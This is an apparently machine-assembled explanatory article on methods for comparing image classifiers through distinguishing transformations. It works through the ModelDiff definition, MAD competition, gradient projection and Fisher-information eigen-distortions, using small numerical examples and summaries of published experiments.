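# Finding input transformations that keep one image classifier's output unchanged while changing another's

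## What does it mean for a transformation to change one classifier and not another?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the scores fit the labels on a collection of example pictures. People usually compare two classifiers by accuracy, the share of pictures not used in training for which the correct class gets the highest score. Two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy and still rely on different features of the picture, such as the animal's outline in one case and its fur in the other.

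Changing a picture and comparing both classifiers' outputs can reveal such a difference. A transformation is a rule for changing any picture, for example by adding a yellow patch. It is a distinguishing transformation if it consistently changes the predictions of one classifier, or one group of classifiers, but not those of another. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this idea.

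### Confidence, loss and invariance

A classifier's raw scores can be any numbers. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability for a class is the classifier's confidence in that class. With only two classes a single score s is enough, namely the amount by which the "cat" score exceeds the "dog" score, and the formula shrinks to

confidence in "cat" = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

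A score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −1 gives 0.27. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

A loss function measures how badly an output fits a given label. The most common one is the negative logarithm of the confidence in that label. If the label is "cat", a confidence of 0.88 in "cat" gives a loss of 0.13, and a confidence of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31. Researchers also use the correct-class margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. In the two-class case, the margin for "cat" is s. A worse prediction has a higher loss and a lower margin.

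A classifier is invariant under a transformation if applying it to the input leaves the output unchanged, and sensitive to it if the output changes. Both terms describe a classifier's relation to a particular transformation, so the same classifier can be invariant under mirroring and sensitive to a change of colour.

Testing a single model in this way is an established practice. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues) describes "stress tests", in which an analyst alters a part of the input that ought to be irrelevant and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, changing the gender of a sentence's subject should not change whether a program classifies the sentence as positive or negative. For a stress test, the analyst must first decide what ought to matter. Finding a distinguishing transformation requires a second classifier instead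 of that judgment, and it can reveal a difference that nobody had an opinion about. It does not show which classifier is behaving properly.

### Two features and two classifiers

Suppose that each picture boils down to two numbers: shape, which is positive for a cat-like outline and negative for a dog-like one, and texture, which is positive for cat-like fur and negative for dog-like fur. Classifier A uses only the first number, and classifier B uses both:

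score of A = 2 × shape

score of B = shape + texture

Take a picture with shape 1 and texture 1. Both classifiers arrive at a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88 in "cat". Now apply a transformation that lowers texture by 3 and leaves shape alone. A's score is still 2. B's score falls to 1 − 2 = −1, its confidence in "cat" falls to 0.27, and its answer flips to "dog". A is invariant under this transformation and B is sensitive to it, so the transformation distinguishes them. Other changes to the same picture have other effects:

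| Change to the picture | Shape | Texture | Confidence of A in "cat" | Confidence of B in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Texture down by 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Shape down by 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Shape down by 1.5, texture up by 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Lowering shape alone changes both classifiers' outputs, A's more than B's, so it does not strictly separate them. Lowering shape while raising texture by the same amount does separate them, this time leaving B's output unchanged. B still uses shape, but the gain in texture offsets the loss in shape. Invariance under one transformation is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the features that the transformation changes. Testing whether it ignores them requires changing the features one at a time.

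The example also shows how accuracy can hide the difference between A and B. In ordinary photographs, cat outlines come with cat fur. If texture equals shape in every test picture, then 2 × shape and shape + texture are always equal, so A and B have the same accuracy and the same confidence on every picture. Even when texture and shape don't match exactly, B's accuracy may not change. With shape 1 and texture −0.5, B's score is 0.5 and its confidence is only 0.62, but its answer is still "cat". B makes a mistake only when the texture contradicts the shape strongly enough to outweigh it. If that happens in one test picture in a hundred, and A gets every picture right, B's accuracy is only one percentage point lower than A's.

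This also happens with real classifiers. Shah and colleagues cite a finding by Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith about classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models with accuracies within 1% of each other varied significantly in shape bias, the tendency to classify by outline more than by surface pattern. Statisticians call the general phenomenon, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but rely on different variables, the Rashomon effect.

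Having the same confidence for every class is a much stronger condition than having the same accuracy. For a broad family of models, earlier mathematical results imply that two models with identical output probabilities also have the same internal representations (the lists of numbers that their layers compute), up to an invertible linear transformation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the probabilities are close but not identical. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee matching representations, because accuracy only counts right answers on one set of pictures. A distinguishing transformation produces pictures outside that set, in which features that occurred together in the set no longer do.

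### The formal definition

Shah and colleagues start from the learning algorithm, meaning the whole recipe that turns a training set into a model: the network's architecture, the optimization method, any random cropping or flipping of the training pictures. They write it as a function

𝒜: (𝒳 × 𝒴)* → ℳ

Here 𝒳 is the set of possible inputs, 𝒴 is the set of labels, and ℳ is a set of models that map inputs to labels. The star means "a list of any length", so 𝒜 takes a list of labelled pictures and returns a model. 𝒜 may be random, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in random order. Running 𝒜 on training sets drawn at random from a data distribution 𝒟 gives a distribution of models, which is the model class that 𝒜 induces.

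The definition then takes two learning algorithms 𝒜₁ and 𝒜₂, with models M₁ and M₂ that come from training with each of them on the same dataset, and a transformation F. It compares two quantities:

effect on M₁ = E[ L₁(F(x), y_c) − L₁(x, y_c) ]

effect on M₂ = E[ L₂(F(x), y_c) − L₂(x, y_c) ]

- x is a picture and F(x) the changed picture. F is a function from 𝒳 to 𝒳, so its output is again a picture that both models can take as input.
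- y_c is one label, the same for every picture. It need not be the true label of x. To find out whether cobwebs push models towards "spider", one sets y_c to "spider" and lays a cobweb over pictures of bears and foxes.
- L₁(x, y_c) is the loss of a model from the first algorithm on picture x with label y_c, and L₂ is the same for the second algorithm. The choice of loss function is open, and the correct-class margin is the paper's own example.
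- E is an average over pictures x and over the randomness in the learning algorithm.

Each line is thus the average difference that F makes to one group of models, which the paper calls a counterfactual effect. F is an (ε, δ)-distinguishing transformation of M₁ with respect to M₂ if, for some label y_c, it has a significant effect on M₁ and not on M₂. The two Greek letters are the thresholds that give "significant" a numerical meaning. Let δ be the smallest effect that counts as a change and ε the largest that still counts as no change, and let vertical bars denote size regardless of sign. The requirement then reads

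|effect on M₁| ≥ δ and |effect on M₂| ≤ ε

The absolute value bars are necessary because a large drop in the second group's loss would otherwise satisfy "at most ε", just as no change would.

In the cat-and-dog example, with the margin as L and "cat" as y_c, lowering texture by 3 has an effect of −3 on B and 0 on A for every picture. With B as M₁ and A as M₂, the transformation therefore qualifies for any δ up to 3 and any ε, including zero.

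Whether a transformation counts as changing a classifier can depend on the choice of L. For example, a picture that is very obviously a cat might have shape 4 and texture 4. Lowering texture by 3 reduces B's score from 8 to 5, the same three points as before, but reduces its confidence only from 0.9997 to 0.993. This is a large effect if we measure margins, but if we measure confidence with ε at 0.01, B counts as unchanged. Both conclusions are correct, so a claim that a classifier "did not react" is incomplete without the scale used. Confidence is an insensitive scale for classifiers that are already nearly certain.

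The definition can also be used to test a hunch. Someone who suspects that the first algorithm's models are more sensitive to texture can apply style transfer, which gives one image the surface look of another, and measure the effect on both algorithms' models. The measurement requires only the models' outputs, and it is the same whether the transformation F came from a hunch or a systematic search. ModelDiff is one such search, and it finds candidate transformations by comparing how the two algorithms use the training data.

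### Groups of models and single models

Shah and colleagues wrote the definition for groups of classifiers rather than two particular ones because training is partly random, and they wanted differences that come from the training recipes.

To extend the example, suppose a learning algorithm produces classifiers with the score 2 × shape + w × texture, where w varies from run to run and averages zero. One run ends with w = 0.5 and another with w = −0.5. Lowering texture by 3 moves the first classifier's score down by 1.5 and the second's up by 1.5. Comparing the second with A, which has w = 0, would show a sensitivity to texture. This finding would be correct for those two classifiers but false as a claim about the algorithm, because the next run might produce a w of the opposite sign, and the average effect on the score over many runs is zero.

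With two fixed classifiers f₁ and f₂, the average over training randomness drops out and only the average over pictures remains:

effect on f₁ = E[ L(f₁(F(x)), y_c) − L(f₁(x), y_c) ], with x the only random quantity

The result then describes two particular sets of weights. This is enough for someone who is choosing between two finished products or checking what an update changed in a model already in use, since neither task depends on how a retrained copy would behave. But the result is only one observation about the effect of a larger training set or a different architecture, so generalizing from it is risky. It is just as risky to infer in the other direction, because a statement that is true on average of the models an algorithm produces can be false of the one model a company has deployed.

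Fixed pairs also take far less compute to study. Estimating a group effect means training many models under each recipe, while a fixed pair requires no further training. A fixed classifier also normally gives the same output every time it receives the same picture, so an analyst can check what F does on each picture without having to rely on an average.

Much of the work on comparing fixed models looks for the inputs on which their outputs differ. In *Interpretable differencing of machine learning models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) locate this region by training a human-readable predictor of how dissimilar two models' outputs are. For A and B, the region would be the pictures where shape and texture differ. A distinguishing transformation adds an intervention, in which we change something in a picture on which A and B may well agree and record which classifier's output changes. This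 comes closer to identifying the feature responsible, because the rest of the picture stays the same.

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents a method for finding and displaying differences between two models' learned representations, and validates it on models with known conceptual differences. However, differences in representation don't always correspond to differences in behavior. For example, two networks could compute the same two internal numbers, one for shape and one for texture, but the first could give texture a weight of zero while the second weights both equally. Their representations would match, but the first would behave exactly like A and the second exactly like B, so they would react differently to a change of fur. Shah and colleagues similarly note that earlier research found older scores of representational similarity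 to be an unreliable test of whether two models function differently.

### What an average can hide

Shah and colleagues' verbal description asks for a change that happens "in a consistent way", but an average cannot guarantee consistency. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.5 in "cat" on every picture in a test set, and a transformation raises it to 0.8 on half of them and lowers it to 0.2 on the rest. The effects of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, so the classifier counts as unaffected under every ε, even though the transformation changed its confidence on every picture.

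Averages can also mislead for the classifier whose output should change. A mean rise of 0.12 may come from a rise of 0.12 on every picture, or from a rise of 0.8 on 15 of every 100 pictures and no change on the rest. The first pattern suggests a feature that has an effect on its own, and the second a feature that has an effect only when certain other features are present.

Under the averaged definition, a transformation can count as leaving A unchanged even if it changes A's confidence on every picture. For an extreme example, suppose the test set is half cats with shape 1 and texture 1, and half dogs with shape −1 and texture −1. A and B both have a confidence in "cat" of 0.88 on the cats and 0.12 on the dogs, which averages 0.50. Let F replace every picture with the same one, which has shape 0 and texture −3. A's confidence in "cat" is then 0.50 everywhere, so F's average effect on A is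 zero. B's confidence is 0.05 everywhere, so F's average effect on B is −0.45. With confidence as the measure, F counts as a distinguishing transformation of B with respect to A, even though it destroys all the information in the test set and changes A's confidence by 0.38 on every picture.

The obvious fix is to average the size of the change, E|change|, rather than the signed change. This is 0.3 in the half-up, half-down case and 0.38 for A in the extreme case, so neither would be mistaken for no change. Counting the share of pictures whose confidence moves by more than some tolerance serves the same purpose. For groups of models, the order of operations also matters. Averaging over training runs first, then taking the size, then averaging over pictures measures whether the algorithm has a tendency on each picture, because it lets random differences between runs cancel out. Taking the size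 for every model and picture separately tests whether each individual model's output stays the same. This is a stricter test, which a group of erratic models will fail even if they have no common tendency.

Falls in confidence can cancel rises when the changes are averaged, but only up to the average starting confidence. With 17 equally common classes, a classifier's average confidence in any one class is usually about 1/17, or 0.06, so falls can cancel an average rise of at most 0.06. With two classes, they can cancel about 0.5. Shah and colleagues reported average changes in confidence on tasks with 17, 2 and 10 classes. A figure near zero is therefore good evidence of invariance in the 17-class task and weaker evidence in the two-class one.

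### Uninformative transformations

Even with per-picture measurements, the definition admits transformations that teach nobody anything. Shah and colleagues point to two kinds.

One kind of transformation produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. The definition lets F be any function, including one that searches separately for a few thousand tiny adjustments to each picture. Such adjustments can have a large effect because they add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them with weights that average 0.01 in size. Shifting every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, a change of about 2.5 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, lowers it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528,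 or about 15. Neural networks are not simple weighted sums, but the calculation gives an idea of how much an invisible change can affect them. With so many numbers to adjust, it is also possible to choose changes whose effects on the other classifier cancel out. According to Shah and colleagues, an imperceptible F that satisfies the definition can be built for any two non-identical learning algorithms, so the existence of such an F shows only that the algorithms differ.

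The other kind turns pictures into something unlike any photograph, such as coloured static. Training shapes a classifier's outputs on pictures like those in the training set but does little to constrain them on other pictures, so two classifiers can easily disagree about static. That disagreement is little evidence of what they rely on when the picture shows a cat. The replacement picture with shape 0 and texture −3 was of this type, since it had extremely dog-like fur on a shape that matched no particular animal.

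Shah and colleagues add two conditions to exclude both. An informative distinguishing transformation must capture a feature that arises naturally in the data, and it must be semantically meaningful, that is, mean something to people. A feature can meet one condition and fail the other. For instance, a certain make of camera can leave a faint pattern in the pixels throughout a dataset that means nothing to people who look at the pictures. People would understand a picture of a cat with wheels, but ordinary collections of cat photographs don't contain one.

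The first condition applies only to the feature, not to the finished picture. Cobwebs occur in photographs of spiders, but a half-transparent cobweb laid over a photograph of a fox is unnatural. Most transformations that add something produce unnatural pictures in this way, so a classifier's reaction may not be to the feature itself. For example, a classifier that reacts to a pasted yellow square may be reacting to yellow, which is natural, or to a hard-edged square, which is not. Pasting a grey square of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

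Neither condition specifies a number. We can measure whether an effect exceeds δ, but deciding whether a feature is meaningful takes judgment, and Shah and colleagues call that part subjective. They give this subjectivity and the number of possible transformations as their two reasons for thinking a direct search for informative transformations futile. Instead, they first look for groups of images that the two algorithms treat differently, then have a person, or a program that matches images with text, propose what the images have in common.

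The second condition favours features that people have words for, but a neural network may not rely on those. Two classifiers might differ mainly in their use of some diffuse statistical property of the background that no observer would pick out. A search limited to meaningful features would miss that difference and find a smaller one that has a name. The condition may be the wrong one for a security team, which needs to know if an invisible change defeats one classifier but not another. Shah and colleagues introduced the two conditions to explain to people which visible features a classifier uses, and the conditions suit that purpose.

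## How can a search hold one model's output fixed while it changes the other's?

Shah and colleagues considered it futile to search directly for informative transformations. Searching directly for any change that separates two models is much easier, as long as both models are differentiable, meaning you can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) showed how to do this for formulas that predict human perception, such as how strong a picture's contrast looks. The same search works on classifiers.

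Researchers usually compare two perceptual models by showing people many pictures and checking which model better predicts their responses. Wang and Simoncelli objected that the space of possible pictures has one dimension per pixel, so even thousands of test pictures cover almost none of it. They proposed instead that a computer construct the few pictures that best distinguish the models.

The competition starts from one picture and produces four. Two have the highest and lowest model 2 values that the search can reach while model 1's value stays the same. For the other two, the models swap roles. People then compare the pictures within each pair. Model 1 gives both pictures in the first pair the same value, so if people easily see a difference between them, model 1 is wrong. The same test applies to model 2 with the second pair.

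Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. One model equates perceived contrast with the difference in brightness between square and background, and the other with that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose that brightness can range from 10 to 100 and the starting picture has a background of 20 and a square of 40:

| Picture | Background | Square | Difference | Difference ÷ background |
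|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Same difference, highest ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Same difference, lowest ratio | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Same ratio, highest difference | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Same ratio, lowest difference | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

If the ratio model is better, people who are asked which square has more contrast should nearly always pick the same picture from the pair with equal differences, and should pick almost at random from the pair with equal ratios. Wang and Simoncelli used this case only to explain the method and ran no experiment on it. The case has two adjustable numbers, so it can be solved with simple algebra, and an evenly spaced grid of test pictures would have worked as well.

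### Projecting out a gradient

Photographs have too many pixels for a grid, and most models are too complicated for algebra. Wang and Simoncelli's general method uses gradients. A model's gradient at a given picture is a list with one number per pixel value, and each number is the rate at which the output rises as that value rises. Moving the picture along the gradient raises the output fastest, and moving it at a right angle to the gradient leaves the output unchanged, at least for very small steps. To raise model 2 while model 1 stays fixed, the search repeats four steps:

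1. Compute both gradients at the current picture, G₁ for model 1 and G₂ for model 2.
2. Remove from G₂ the part that points along G₁, which leaves G = G₂ − (G₂·G₁ / G₁·G₁) G₁. The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
3. Move the picture a short distance along G.
4. Compute model 1's gradient at the new picture, and move along it just far enough to restore model 1's original value.

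For example, if a picture has only two pixel values, G₁ might be (1, 0) and G₂ might be (3, 4). Then G₂·G₁ is 3 and G₁·G₁ is 1, so the permitted direction is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Model 2's output rises by 4 per unit of distance in this direction, compared with 5 along its own gradient. Keeping model 1's output fixed therefore makes model 2's output rise a fifth more slowly.

Step 4 is necessary because gradients change from point to point. Suppose that x and y are the changes to the two pixel values, that model 1's output is x + 0.1y², and that model 2's is 3x + 4y. The gradients at the start are the ones above. Moving by half of (0, 4) leads to the point (0, 2), where model 2's output has risen by 8 and model 1's has risen from 0 to 0.4. Model 1's gradient there is (1, 0.4), and moving back along it leads to about (−0.35, 1.86). At that point, model 1's output is 0 again and model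 2's is still 6.4 higher than at the start.

The search stops when the picture barely changes from one round to the next. It may have reached only a local peak, where every small step leads down although a higher peak exists elsewhere. So if people can't tell the resulting pictures apart, the reason may be only that the search stopped at a local peak. But as Wang and Simoncelli point out, a visible difference counts against the fixed model no matter how the search found it.

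### The image-quality experiment

Wang and Simoncelli applied the method to two formulas for the quality of a distorted photograph. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the pixels of the distorted photograph and those of the original. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares averages, variances and correlations within small windows. SSIM had already predicted people's ratings significantly better than MSE on a database of 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, but these covered only a few kinds of distortion.

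For the competition, they took 10 photographs, added random noise at 10 different strengths, and ran the search from each noisy picture. This gave 200 pairs, half with equal MSE and half with equal SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, saw every pair twice, next to the original photograph, and chose the picture with higher quality.

At low noise, the five people chose at chance level for both kinds of pair. At medium and high noise, they distinguished equal-MSE pairs much more reliably than equal-SSIM pairs, so SSIM won. The competition also exposed a weakness in SSIM. In one equal-SSIM pair, the search had concentrated the damage in a few areas of one picture, where it was extremely noticeable. At high noise, the five people disagreed widely about which picture in an equal-SSIM pair was better.

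The method also works when one of the competing metrics uses a neural network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a competition between LPIPS, which measures the distance between images with a deep network, and LASI, which is based on linear prediction.

### Constraints and penalties for classifiers

Unlike a quality formula, a classifier has many outputs and needs no original picture for comparison. To change classifier B while A stays fixed, we can search for a change δ to the picture x that solves

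maximize L_B(x + δ), subject to f_A(x + δ) = f_A(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here L_B is B's loss for some label, f_A is the list of A's class scores, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and r is the limit on that size. This is a hard constraint, because A's scores may not change at all. With 1,000 classes, the search has to remove from B's gradient every component along the gradients of A's 1,000 scores, which is feasible but requires solving 1,000 linear equations at each step.

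A looser constraint, which only requires the top class to stay the same, may be enough for some purposes. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses it for a related problem, in which an attacker tries to distort the explanation of a classifier's prediction without changing the prediction. With two classes, this constraint would let A's confidence fall from 0.99 to 0.51, so it would be a poor test of whether A is invariant.

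The other approach allows A's output to move but makes the movement costly. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) does this in another attack on explanations, by adding a penalty for the squared change in the classifier's probabilities. For two classifiers the objective becomes

maximize L_B(x + δ) − λ ‖p_A(x + δ) − p_A(x)‖²

where p_A is the list of A's probabilities and λ sets the price of changing them. In plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage*, the manual page of a software library for synthesizing test images, the developers use a penalty of this kind for Wang and Simoncelli's competition, because they found that projecting gradients works less well in general. The user has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. In the manual's own example, the developers had to change it when they swapped the roles of MSE and SSIM.

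In the two-pixel example, let a and b be the changes to the pixel values, each between −1 and 1. B's output changes by 3a + 4b and A's by a, so the search maximizes 3a + 4b − λa². The best b is always 1, and the best a is 3/(2λ), or 1 if that is smaller. With λ at 1.5, A's output drifts by 1, as much as if there were no penalty. With λ at 15 it drifts by 0.1, and with λ at 150 by 0.01. The drift never reaches zero, so anyone who uses a penalty should report how much A's output moved. A very large λ also slows the search, because almost any step then lowers the objective.

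### Why solutions are plentiful

Keeping A's 1,000 class scores fixed imposes 1,000 equations on a small change to the picture, and each equation removes at most one direction. A picture with 150,528 pixel values therefore has at least 149,528 independent directions in which A's scores stay fixed to first order, meaning for changes so small that the gradients stay constant. If B's gradient had no particular relation to A's 1,000 gradients, projecting them out would remove about 0.7% of its squared length. That would leave 99.7% of its length, so the search could change B's output almost as fast as it could without holding A's fixed.

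Measurements of real networks are consistent with this. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.6 in the two-pixel example. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found cosines close to 0 between different ImageNet models on most images. *FlyHack* (2026) compared small convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) of the same size that started training from different random numbers. Their average cosine was −0.08, based on only three pairs of networks.

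The angle between two networks' gradients also affects whether an attack on one fools the other. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. Among the attacks counted in the comparison, the median share that also fooled the partner network was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

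An attack can fool one network and not another even if nobody designed it to do so. In an experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), an average of 44.28 mutually perpendicular changes per picture fooled one network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second, so about 19 per picture fooled only the first.

However, gradients only describe how the outputs respond to very small changes in a picture. The 2016 work that found nearly perpendicular gradients also found that the boundaries between classes lie in similar places in different models. A larger step may therefore move the picture across a boundary in both classifiers, even if the first small step affected only one of them. The search has to keep checking A's output as it moves, which is the purpose of Wang and Simoncelli's correction step.

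Most of the changes this search finds are uninformative in Shah and colleagues' sense, because almost none of the 149,528 free directions corresponds to a feature people can name. Following the gradient also tends to spread tiny adjustments across the whole picture, so the result is typically an adversarial example that leaves model A's output unchanged. Wang and Simoncelli warned earlier that the pictures from their competition may be highly unnatural.

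Such changes are still useful for identifying a model rather than understanding it, because identification doesn't require a pattern that people can describe. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes searching for alterations that cause the same error in a company's classifier and in stolen copies of it, but not in independently trained classifiers.

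Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) varied the search by synthesizing "controversial stimuli", which are images that two networks classify differently. A 2020 competition between ImageNet classifiers used existing photographs instead. Level set traversal uses a single classifier and moves through images that give the same output.

### Measuring sensitivity in every direction

A search along gradients returns one changed picture and gives no indication of how the models would respond to other changes. The Fisher information matrix describes a model's response to every small change at once. Suppose a model computes a list of numbers f(x) from a picture x, and suppose that random noise of equal size affects each number. The matrix is then

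I = JᵀJ

where J is a table of derivatives with one row for each number in f(x) and one column for each pixel value. The sensitivity to a small change u is

d(u) = √(uᵀ I u)

This sensitivity is the length of the resulting change in f(x). If I is the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1), a change of (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 2 and a change of (0, 1) has a sensitivity of 1.

One can also compute the matrix from a classifier's probabilities. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that with two classes this matrix has rank one, so all first-order sensitivity lies along a single direction, the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Changes at a right angle to that direction have no first-order effect.

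In the earlier cat-and-dog example, A's score is 2 × shape and B's is shape + texture. If shape changes by a and texture by b, A's sensitivity is proportional to |2a| and B's to |a + b|, with the same constant of proportionality when both are equally confident. A's sensitivity is zero if only texture changes, and B's is zero if texture rises by as much as shape falls. These are the same two kinds of change that separated A from B before, but here they can be derived from the matrices instead of guessed.

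Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used the matrix to test models of human vision. They looked for the changes of a fixed size to which a model is most and least sensitive. These "eigen-distortions" are the eigenvectors of I with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and the model predicts that they will be the most and least noticeable changes. For diag(4, 1), they are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

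For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the matrix has about 22.7 billion entries. Berardino and colleagues avoid storing it by using power iteration, which starts from random noise, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. A program can calculate each product without writing out the matrix. Each multiplication amplifies the most sensitive direction more than the others, so after enough rounds only that direction remains. A second run, with the largest eigenvalue subtracted from each diagonal entry, finds the least sensitive direction.

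They then measured how strong each distortion had to be before people could pick out the distorted picture 75% of the time. If the model is good, the "least noticeable" distortion should have to be much stronger than the "most noticeable" one for people to detect it that often.

Three of the models, which Berardino and colleagues had fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted pictures, predicted the ratings of held-out pictures almost equally well. The correlations were 0.86 for a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 adjustable parameters, 0.84 for a weighted version of VGG16 (a deep network trained to recognize objects), and 0.82 for a model of early visual processing with 12 parameters. In tests with 19 people, however, the eigen-distortions of the early-vision model matched human sensitivity much better than those of the other two, so the model with the lowest correlation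 made the best predictions about pictures outside the database.

### Comparing two or more models

Eigen-distortions describe one model at a time, so they can miss a difference between two models. Suppose model A's matrix is diag(100, 25, 1) and model B's is diag(100, 4, 1). Both models are most sensitive along the first coordinate and least sensitive along the third, so their eigen-distortions are identical. Along the second coordinate, A's sensitivity is 5 and B's is 2, but the eigen-distortions don't point in that direction.

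Zhou, Chun and colleagues, in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, instead look for the changes that make the ratio

uᵀ I_A u / uᵀ I_B u

as large and as small as possible. The solutions satisfy I_A u = μ I_B u, which mathematicians call a generalized eigenvalue problem, and each μ is the value of the ratio for its u. They are known as generalized eigen-distortions.

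Let I_A be diag(4, 1) and I_B be diag(1, 4). For a change (a, b), the ratio is (4a² + b²) / (a² + 4b²). Its maximum is 4, at (1, 0), where A's sensitivity is 2 and B's is 1. Its minimum is 1/4, at (0, 1), where A's sensitivity is 1 and B's is 2. At (1, 1) the ratio is 1, so that change would not help tell the models apart.

B's output can still change when the ratio is large. At (1, 0), B is half as sensitive as A, and whether that counts as "no change" depends on the tolerance. To hold B fixed to first order, u must lie in B's null space, the set of changes for which B's sensitivity is exactly zero. When a model has more input pixel values than independent outputs, Zhou and colleagues search its null space for the change to which the other model is most sensitive. The null-space requirement is the same as in gradient projection, but applied to many outputs at once.

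They tested this version on two autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. Both were trained on handwritten digits, one with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights and the other with a penalty that favours small weights. Their reconstruction errors were similar, at 0.017 and 0.012. Two people judged which of two distortions was more noticeable for each of 200 digits, and their answers favoured the first network for 78% and 80% of the digits, even though its reconstruction error was slightly larger.

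For more than two models, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Four models form six pairs, which would require 12 generalized eigen-distortions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, reduce this to two distortions for any number of models. They choose u and v to maximize the variance, across the models, of

log( d(u) / d(v) )

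This quantity is positive for a model more sensitive to u and negative for one more sensitive to v. Dividing one sensitivity by the other removes the model's overall scale, so multiplying all of a network's responses by ten leaves the value unchanged. With two models, the method gives the generalized eigen-distortions.

We can add a third model with the matrix diag(1, 1) to the previous pair. If u is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), the log ratios are 0.69 for A, −0.69 for B and 0 for the new model, with a variance of 0.32. If u is (1, 1) and v is (1, −1), all three log ratios are 0, so the variance is too. The search would select the first choice of u and v, which places the three models at different points on a line.

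### What principal distortions found

Feather and colleagues first compared four early-vision models, from a simple filter to the full model that had done best in Berardino and colleagues' experiment. The four models had clearly different log ratios for the principal distortions, but not for random ones. They then scaled the two principal distortions so that a given model was equally sensitive to both. If that model matches human vision, both should look equally strong. When the distortions were scaled for either of the two intermediate models, one was obvious and the other invisible, but when they were scaled for the full model or the simplest one, both were visible.

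This was a judgment by eye, without an experiment on observers. The simplest model's good result also contrasts with the earlier study, in which it predicted human ratings worst, with a correlation of 0.66. A model can agree with people on two distortions while disagreeing on many others. Feather and colleagues propose using the pair to discard the models furthest from human sensitivity, then computing a new pair for the rest.

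They next compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, two older convolutional networks for ImageNet, leaving out the final classification stage. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was consistently more sensitive to distortions in busy, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth areas such as an even background. This difference held across three copies of each network trained from different random starting weights, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than a particular training run.

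The busy areas of a photograph often belong to the main object, so the networks might have differed in their sensitivity to objects and backgrounds rather than to fine detail. To test this, Feather and colleagues blurred either the foreground or the background of 72 photographs. The distortion that affected AlexNet more moved towards the part that was still sharp, and the one that affected ResNet50 more moved towards the blurred part. So the networks differ in their sensitivity to fine detail, whether it is in the foreground or the background.

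The matrices came from internal layers, so the classifiers' answers might not have followed the same pattern. Feather and colleagues checked this by adding the distortions to the 72 photographs in increasing amounts, and each distortion changed one network's predictions far more than the other's. The largest distortions had a length of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread over 150,528 numbers, this is a typical change of 0.0026, which is less than one step on a 256-step brightness scale. Each distorted picture is therefore close to an adversarial example, and only the pattern across many pictures can be described in terms people understand.

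The method also distinguished two more recent architectures, EfficientNet and a vision transformer (ViT). The ViT cuts the picture into square patches before processing it, and the distortion it was more sensitive to contained a visible grid with squares the size of those patches.

Feather and colleagues added versions of AlexNet and ResNet50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have altered textures meant to make networks rely more on shape. The principal distortions still separated the networks by architecture and looked much as before. When they instead added adversarially trained versions (trained on adversarial examples, so that small alterations affect them less), the distortions separated the networks by training. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive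 to smooth changes of colour or to shading around edges.

Despite this result, training on Stylized ImageNet may still have changed which features the networks use. Principal distortions pick out the largest difference in sensitivity among the chosen models, so they can miss a smaller one. Sensitivity to tiny changes also differs from reliance on shape or texture. Replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin changes the picture a lot, and a network may respond to that differently than it does to faint noise.

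### Small changes and changes without a name

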